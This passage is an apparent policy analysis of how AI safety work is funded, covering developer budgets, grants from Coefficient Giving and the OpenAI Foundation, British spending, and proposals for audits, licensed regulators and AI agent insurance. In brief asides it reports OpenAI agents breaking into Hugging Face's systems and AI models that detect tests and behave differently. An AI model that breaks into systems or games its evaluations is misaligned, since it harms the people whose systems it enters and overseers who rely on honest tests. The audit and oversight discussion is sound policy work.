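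The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a developer promises 20 per cent of its 100,000 chips and has a million chips four years later, the promised chips are 2 per cent of the new total.

Data on staff numbers are just as patchy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the company had fallen from about 30 to 16. That estimate is more than two years old, and it leaves out people who work on misuse and everyday errors. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage severe risks, but they are a poor guide to how many people will carry out the plans.

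Even with a full budget, people could disagree about which spending counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do damage and easier to sell, so a developer could reasonably record that work as safety or as product development.

Developers' grants to outsiders are easier to find, but they are small. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute. That is about 0.006 per cent of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropies, have supported a joint fund of just over $10 million since October 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

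OpenAI's largest outside commitment is $1 billion for cyberdefence, announced in September 2026 after a group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The commitment consists of AI tools, training and technical help, initially for American operators of essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This could greatly benefit a water company, for example. But giving away access to a model costs its developer less than the list price, and some recipients may become customers.

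### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The figures in this table come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Year | AI safety and security | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
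| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for more than $1 billion | More than $150 million so far |

In 2025, this one funder committed 56 per cent as much to AI safety as investors put into all the companies on New Market Pitch's safety list. Excluding LMArena from the list raises the figure to 67 per cent.

Coefficient also increased its funding faster than venture investors did. Its AI safety commitments more than doubled in 2025, while safety companies raised about 70 per cent more. If its forecast is right, its commitments will grow at least 2.8 times in 2026, about as fast as funding for AI companies grew in the first nine months. No law or customer required the increase. Coefficient's main reason is that many experts now expect AI to transform society sooner than they used to. It also wants organisations to start growing before new donors arrive, since hiring takes time.

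Coefficient's biggest recent grants pay for work with no obvious customer. Its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, will support Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose work includes studying how to stop an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on safety. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation, whereas a venture round can take months.

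A shortage of people may now limit this kind of research more than a shortage of money. Coefficient Giving reports that a lack of its own staff is the main limit on its expansion, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. But it still turns down some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. An extra $100 million might fund some useful projects, but part of it would probably go to higher salaries for people already in the field.

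### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could eventually give far more. At the end of 2025, it held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It has promised to spend $25 billion on two programmes, AI resilience and disease research.

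Zaremba doesn't explain how the foundation will divide the $25 billion or by when it will have spent it, and neither does the foundation's chair, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. AI resilience covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. If disease research took half of the $25 billion and these four areas shared the rest equally, model safety would get about $3 billion. That is only an eighth of the total, but it would still be an enormous sum for the field.

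Almost none of the OpenAI Foundation's giving in 2025 paid for AI safety. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, of which $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In October 2026, it gave another $50 million to 163 non-profits for purposes such as community services, the arts and local journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

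The foundation has since sped up its grantmaking. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants of all kinds over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Even if all the money paid out had gone to the two programmes in the pledge, the foundation would have spent less than 4 per cent of the $25 billion.

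American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation does not count as one, so it can give more slowly. If the rule applied, it would have to distribute about $8 billion a year.

### Governments

In October 2026, the British government announced about £600 million ($800 million) in funding, mostly to defend against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), also covered help for British AI companies.

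The UK has pledged an additional £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The figure excludes the institute's existing budget, so it doesn't show how much the institute spends in a year.

The largest part of the £600 million goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. This work could save many lives whether or not AI contributed to an outbreak, so counting all of it as AI safety spending would overstate the total.

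Other governments started with much less. Canada launched its AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which was worth less than Coefficient's first grant to Tsimerman's institute. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute that same year.

Even the British package is small next to investment in AI itself. It equals about 0.16 per cent of the $487 billion or more that AI companies raised in the first nine months of 2026. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

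### Which work suits which payer

Suppose a method for catching a model that hides sabotage in the code it writes costs $8 million to develop and would be worth $2 million to each of ten developers. The total benefit is $20 million, but no developer would pay $8 million for something worth $2 million to it. Once the method is public, all ten can use it free. A startup could keep the method secret and sell it, but then outside researchers couldn't check whether it worked. A donor can pay the $8 million and give the method away.

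Basic alignment research and public evaluations of AI models are often what economists call public goods, which seldom make good venture investments. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that infrastructure such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in saying so, but Redwood's recent history supports his claim. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI brought it in to help analyse the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood could take on the work without depending on OpenAI for its budget.

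METR, another non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. Donations make that policy possible, but an evaluator still needs the developer's cooperation to see a model before release.

Developers are best placed to do work that requires changing the model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Governments are better suited to tests that need secret information about those weapons, and they can require developers to give them access to models. But Berger points out that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Philanthropy may be part of the reason, since Irving was chief scientist at the AI Security Institute before he led Resolution. When a donor hires an expert away from a government, total spending on safety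 rises more than the amount of safety work does.

Some of this money goes to risks that venture investors neglect. The OpenAI Foundation has programmes on jobs and on young people's use of AI, two subjects that no company on New Market Pitch's governance list addresses. Britain and Coefficient both fund defences against biological threats, where the public has the most to lose and few customers would buy protection.

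Work against everyday unfairness, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, has no comparable backer. Neither Coefficient nor the OpenAI Foundation lists such decisions among the priorities in its announcements. Their money therefore doesn't make up for the low venture funding for bias tests, and that shortfall matters to applicants whom a bank's AI agent wrongly turns down.

### Why the totals don't add up

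The largest recent announcements look impressive side by side.

| Announcement | Headline amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience and disease research | $25 billion | A pledge with no published end date |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety in 2026 | More than $1 billion | Commitments, some of them for several years |
| OpenAI, cyberdefence | $1 billion | Tools, training and technical help |
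| British government, AI security | About £600 million | Planned spending |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, British biosecurity | Up to £200 million | Credits for using their models |

These amounts total about $28 billion, or 45 times what safety companies raised in 2025. But almost nine tenths of that is the foundation's pledge, which also covers disease research and has no deadline. A venture round, by contrast, is usually money that a company already has or will soon receive.

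Grants that run for several years cause a milder version of the same problem. Epoch AI's $68 million averages about $23 million a year over three years. Counting it all in 2026 would triple the apparent spending from that grant for the year and show none for the next two.

Money in joint funds can be counted twice. The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution, a fifth of the total, is the same money as the $7.5 million grant it announced. Listing the whole fund under government grants and OpenAI's grant under developers' spending would count OpenAI's contribution twice.

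Some grant money also goes back to the technology industry. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power, which they may well rent from companies that supply or invest in AI developers. The same dollars can then be counted first as safety funding and later as AI revenue, though this doesn't make the research less useful.

### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

Philanthropy may soon grow much larger because of the planned stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Smith reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10 per cent of that each year, all causes together would receive about $37 billion annually, but nobody knows how much would go to AI safety.

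Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. The danger of a fall in valuations depends on its cause. If AI progress stalls, the need for new safety research may fall along with the money for it. If a price war or a serious accident causes the fall, the need could stay the same or grow as grants run out.

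Donors whose money comes from shares in AI companies may also face a conflict of interest. An evaluator they fund might find a flaw that justifies delaying a model by three months, and the delay could reduce the value of the shares that pay the evaluator's salaries. Even if donors don't suppress such findings, they could influence safety work by favoring projects that make models safer without slowing their release.

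The OpenAI Foundation is the most exposed, since nearly all its wealth is in the company whose models it wants independent institutions to test. Coefficient is less exposed. Moskovitz's fortune came originally from Facebook, although he also invested early in Anthropic, and Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient has also been broadening its support, and more than $200 million of the funding it directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. But if most of its new donors turn out to be Anthropic employees, Coefficient will depend more heavily on the price of AI shares.

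## What could bring more private money into safety?

A law that made companies buy outside testing would probably bring in more private money than any appeal to investors. Privacy law is the best precedent, since it helped OneTrust raise $410 million. But companies can obey such a law by buying tests that find nothing, so its effect on safety would depend heavily on who checks the testers. Investor disclosure, insurance and public funding could also bring in money, mostly for a narrower set of risks.

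### Telling investors more

Moreira Tomei and colleagues want AI companies to publish a standard set of facts about their systems, much as listed companies publish accounts. Each company would report where its training data came from, how often it tests its models by attacking them and what it finds, and how much computing power it uses each quarter for training, safety work and serving customers. The computing figures would be especially useful because outsiders now have to rely on promises and former staff to learn how much developers spend on safety.

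The companies would pay for the reporting. In return, a company that could show it was careful might raise money on better terms, which would give it a reason to buy tests and controls.

Missing information can push investors either way. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe its effect on λ, an investor's dislike of uncertainty, like this:

λ = λ₀ × e^(s × I)

Here λ₀ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty when fully informed, I is the amount of information missing, and s is how the investor reacts to missing information. The startup in the earlier example was worth $40 million to an investor with a λ of 0.5. If that investor was fully informed, λ₀ is 0.5. When I is 1 and s is 0.5, λ rises to 0.82 and the value falls to $33.5 million. If s is −0.5 instead, λ falls to 0.30 and the value rises to $43.9 million. Disclosure would therefore help a careful company with nervous investors and hurt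 a careless one whose investors were too optimistic. The values of s are only illustrations.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest that using 1 per cent of managed assets to encourage responsible AI could mobilise about $330 billion. They count $5 trillion in hedge funds, $5 trillion in private equity, $11 trillion in sovereign wealth funds and $12 trillion in American pension funds, for a total of $33 trillion. But pension and sovereign wealth funds invest partly through hedge funds and private equity firms, so this total probably counts some money twice. Without hedge funds and private equity, 1 per cent would be $230 billion.

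A bigger problem is that most of these assets are shares, bonds and property that someone already owns. If a pension fund sells $1 billion of shares in a careless company and buys shares in a careful one, the money goes to other investors. The careful company gains only if a higher share price later lets it raise new money more cheaply. The $330 billion figure is also nearly as much as all private investment in AI in 2025, so it can't be a realistic estimate of what safety work would receive.

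Investors who consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors have already tried something similar. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite a projection that asset managers would manage $33.9 trillion in ESG funds by 2026, so large investors are evidently willing to use such information. But companies report it inconsistently, which lets some look greener than they are. The finance researchers Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six ESG rating agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores. More than half of the disagreement came from agencies measuring the same thing in different ways.

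Moreira Tomei and colleagues warn that AI companies could engage in "safety washing", and argue that standard measures would prevent it. These would make companies easier to compare, but some are easy to inflate. For example, a developer could double its count of adversarial tests by running each one twice.

Investor pressure can also change direction. One of the paper's examples is BP, which lost $105 billion in market value after its 2010 oil spill and later put $5 billion a year towards cleaner energy. In 2025, with investors pressing for higher returns, BP cut its planned spending on cleaner energy to at most $2 billion a year.

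Disclosure helps people outside the company least. If a bank published evidence that its AI loan agent turned away creditworthy self-employed applicants, its shareholders might not care unless a fine or a boycott followed. The evidence could still help journalists and regulators, who might then give shareholders a reason to care.

Small companies would struggle most to afford reporting. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite research in which tripling a startup's compliance costs turned a 13 per cent operating margin into a 7 per cent loss. They recommend lighter requirements for smaller companies, which would spare most governance startups the expense but leave some risky products undisclosed.

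### Requiring outside tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and evaluators would work inside each developer with roughly an employee's access.

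A narrower bill in Congress would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Developers would pay for most of this testing, but there are too few of them to create a large market. If four developers each bought two audits a year at $10 million per audit, a price that is a guess, all the testers together would earn $80 million a year. At ten times revenue, they would be worth $800 million. A $500 million fund that owned 15 per cent of every tester would hold $120 million in shares, less than a quarter of what it needs to get its money back.

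Required frontier testing could therefore do a lot for safety while attracting little venture capital. Non-profits such as METR, or testers content with a steady income, may suit the work better. Much of the groundwork for testing is also missing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found that the methods of measurement and the institutions that would assess developers were far less developed than other parts of OpenAI's own proposal for regulation, even though the rest of the plan depends on them.

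*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a much larger private market. The government would set the results that companies must achieve and license several private regulators to make sure they do. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators.

For bank lending, the government might limit how many creditworthy applicants an AI agent may wrongly refuse. The bank would choose a licensed regulator and pay its fees. That regulator might inspect the agent's decisions with its own software, order changes and fine the bank if it ignored them. Officials would check random samples of loans and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose banks kept exceeding the limit. Since all the regulators would face the same limit, they would compete on cost and convenience.

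A private regulator that found a cheaper way to meet the limit would keep the profit, so investors would have a reason to fund the research. Clark and Hadfield hope safety staff would leave AI companies to start such businesses. *Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market and asks whether the startups could survive or AI companies would buy them. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo shows that acquisition is a real danger, although a licence could forbid a developer from owning its regulator.

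Clark and Hadfield examine several industries that already rely on private checkers. Credit rating agencies are the worst precedent. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the companies and governments that issued bonds began to pay instead. American financial rules made a good rating necessary for selling many bonds, so issuers needed a high rating more than an accurate one. The government barely supervised the agencies and shielded them from lawsuits. In 2008, the agencies suddenly downgraded whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk.

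Medical device auditing is a more encouraging example. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single report from a licensed private auditor, and their officials watch some of the audits in person. The number of manufacturers taking part grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This shows that companies will pay for private audits when five countries accept the same report. In 2020, Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge whether the programme worked.

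The main lesson is that the government has to supervise the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes an independent body that would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the American board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The paper also calls for standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a levy on all developers, with the oversight body choosing who audits whom.

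Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If the developer chooses and pays that evaluator, the evaluator has the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency paid by the issuer it rates.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which would tell readers how much to trust an audit. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer says. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level, so a law requiring such an audit now would produce either false assurance or no assurance.

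### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that the largest developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

The concern about costs is reasonable, since audits costing $20 million a year would equal 0.02 per cent of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in early 2026, but 1 per cent of the $2 billion that Mistral and Reflection AI each raised in 2025. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

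Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, so they would not cover most of the custom models Sacks has in mind. A size threshold could also spare smaller developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. Exempting small models would protect competition but leave that risk unaddressed.

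Some developers also have little to lose from ignoring the market. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has no business customers who could insist on an audit. A legal duty would cover such a company, though Congress may not impose one soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto new AI rules.

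### Liability and insurance

Insurance turns a company's uncertain liability for future harm into a yearly premium. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines an insurance policy with a standard and an audit.

The standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents. AIUC, quoted in Reinsurance News, compares it with SOC 2, a security audit that business customers often ask software suppliers to pass. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, gives the example of an agent that might pay a refund without authority. To prevent this, the company that runs the agent limits which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can spend, and records each action. The company may also require a person to approve sensitive payments.

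A tester then tries to make the agent break those limits, and the company fixes any faults before a second test. The audit firm Schellman collects evidence that the controls exist, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Certified companies can then get insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was an early customer, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable, whose agents write software, obtained a certificate with insurance from the Lloyd's market in August.

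The company selling the agent pays, mainly because a certificate helps it win large customers. Investors seem to like the idea. A co-founder of Anthropic backed AIUC's $15 million seed round, according to Fortune (2025), and *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has since raised $40 million. Buying insurance is still voluntary, so Neely, a consultant, overstates the case in arguing that a business cannot use an agent that nobody will insure.

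AIUC earns money from a standard it wrote and from certificates it issues, so it has an incentive to pass customers. Insurance corrects this incentive only to the extent that AIUC shares the cost of claims. If Lloyd's insurers bear nearly all of that cost, they need to check AIUC's tests themselves.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that insurers charge less to companies with good security and refuse to cover some with poor security. But insurers can do this only for losses they know how to price.

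Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 2 per cent chance a year of losing $5 million through an AI agent's mistake. The expected total is $100 million a year. If the mistakes are unrelated, the total will usually fall between about $55 million and $145 million, and an insurer can set a sensible premium. Now suppose all the banks rent the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that would hit them all in the same week. If that flaw also has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, the insurer would, on average, pay nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $5 billion in the other. The expected total is still $100 million a year, but a single $5 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

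AIUC recommends in its submission that financial institutions and regulators track how many firms depend on the same model, agent platform or data source. Tracking this would help insurers limit their exposure and might also create demand for research on shared flaws, which no single bank has much reason to fund.

Insurers could pass some of these losses to other investors through catastrophe bonds. A pension fund buys the bond and earns interest, but loses some or all of its money if a defined disaster happens. But if the bond pays out only when a cloud service stops for 24 hours, an insurer whose clients lose billions in a 20-hour outage gets nothing. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite a similar mismatch between payout triggers and real losses in the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, when a faulty update crashed computers around the world.

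Some harms are too large for private insurance to cover. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so an engineered virus that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm. American nuclear operators jointly provide about $16 billion of cover for an accident, and Congress decides how to handle losses above that. This arrangement made nuclear plants easier to finance, but it also relieved their owners of the largest losses. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday use of AI systems, not with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

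Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. This could reduce demand for AI testing, because an insurer that doesn't cover AI has no reason to require it. But when an exclusion is clear, a business knows it is carrying the risk itself and may buy specialist cover. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require AI developers to hold explicit cover before selling to the state.

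### Public money that draws in private money

The British government has tried to build up the country's AI assurance market directly. Its September 2025 plan included an £11 million fund for new ways of testing AI systems. The government also asked a group of professional bodies and companies to draft a code of ethics for people who check AI, a list of the skills they need, and guidance on the information they should be able to see.

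The fund is worth about $15 million, the same as the median round on New Market Pitch's governance list. It can pay for several useful methods, but it won't noticeably increase the industry's funding unless private investors follow. A 2024 survey for the government counted 524 firms in the British assurance market, but only 84 specialised in assurance. Most of the rest were larger businesses that could probably pay for their own research.

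Small early grants have helped energy startups raise private money. The economist Sabrina Howell compared American energy startups that narrowly won government research grants with those that narrowly missed out. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. Larger second grants had little effect. The first grants seem to have helped mainly by paying for prototypes. Grants of this size therefore suit a startup trying out a testing method on a rented model better than one doing interpretability research, since running large models many times can cost far more than $150,000.

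Governments could also invest alongside private funds. This can help a fund that is already nearly attractive to investors, but it can't make a small market large. In one version, the government gets back only the money it put in, and private investors keep all the profit. The fund of 25 steady businesses turned $500 million into about $563 million over ten years. If the government had supplied half the money on those terms, private investors' gain would have doubled from 12 to 25 per cent, which is still only about 2 per cent a year.

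Officials also risk paying for projects that investors would have funded anyway. Agent security is an example, because Noma and Zenity each raised $100 million or more without public money. Public money is most useful where private buyers are missing, as with tests for unfair loan refusals.

A purchase commitment creates a buyer for a product that might otherwise lack one. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received an extra payment on their early doses and agreed to a low maximum price afterwards. The donors paid only when countries ordered vaccines that met the agreed standard, so manufacturers bore the risk of failure. Because the vaccines were already close to completion, the case is weaker evidence that commitments would work for products not yet invented.

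AI safety products are harder to specify than vaccines. A government that promised $100 million for "a reliable way to detect a deceptive model" would have trouble deciding who had earned it. It could instead train 50 models, give some of them hidden faults, and pay for a method that identified the faulty ones with few false alarms. Developers would still need to check that the method worked on models whose faults arose by accident.

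Ordinary government purchasing could work faster. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy frontier AI for fields such as health and defence. The American military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, could influence many suppliers this way. Taxpayers would bear some of the cost through higher prices, and Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that strict purchasing rules can keep out small suppliers.

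### Comparing the proposals

The table judges what each proposal would do for the level and direction of safety spending, and for its response to new risks.

| Proposal | Who pays | Level | Direction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor disclosure | AI companies | Small rise | Risks that could cost investors money | Quick for risks that companies must report |
| Required frontier tests | Frontier developers | Moderate rise, from few customers | Severe risks | Automatic, if every new model needs a test |
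| Licensed private regulators | All companies in the industry | Large rise | Whatever results the government sets | Slow, unless the government updates them |
| Liability and insurance | Companies that sell or use AI | Moderate to large rise | Losses that courts can trace and insurers can price | Usually yearly, when policies renew |
| Grants and co-investment | Taxpayers and investors | Small rise at present budgets | Any risk that officials choose | Slow, because officials must approve each project |
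| Purchase commitments | Taxpayers, once a product works | Depends on the sum promised | Risks with a measurable remedy | Slow |

Required frontier tests do best on direction and response, because spending would rise whenever developers released more models, even if nobody had suffered a loss. Licensed regulators and insurance could attract far more investment, since they have thousands of potential customers. A government that wanted both advantages would need at least two policies. In Tsoy's analysis, standards for developers and standards for their customers have different effects, so the government would have to design the two policies together.

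### Paying for paperwork

Each of these proposals could increase spending without reducing harm, because compliance work can miss the most serious dangers. Before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety checking at Boeing to the company's own staff. According to Clark and Hadfield, government investigators found in 2015 that the agency's inspectors concentrated on minor paperwork errors instead of the systems most important for safety. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did checks on the agency's behalf, and reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

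Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model may detect when it is being tested and behave differently, much as some diesel cars contained software that lowered their emissions during official tests. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to keep their questions private and developers to promise not to train on them. They also want each audit report to list the conditions under which it stops being valid, because an audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model.

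Regulators could also test the testers by planting faults in a loan agent and sending it to every company that wants a licence. Suppose they plant 20 faults, and a careful tester has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one while a careless tester has a 40 per cent chance. If the pass mark is 12 faults, the careful tester passes 99 per cent of the time and the careless one about 6 per cent. A bank that initially thought its tester was 50 per cent likely to be careful could raise that to about 95 per cent after a pass. Watching the agent for a year without a serious failure would have raised it only to 50.3 per cent.

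Testers might work harder on an agent if they suspected officials had planted it to check their work, so officials would have to disguise it as an ordinary client's or watch real audits, as they do for medical devices. Officials could plant only the kinds of fault they already understand, so the method would work much better for biased loan decisions than for a model that hides its aims.
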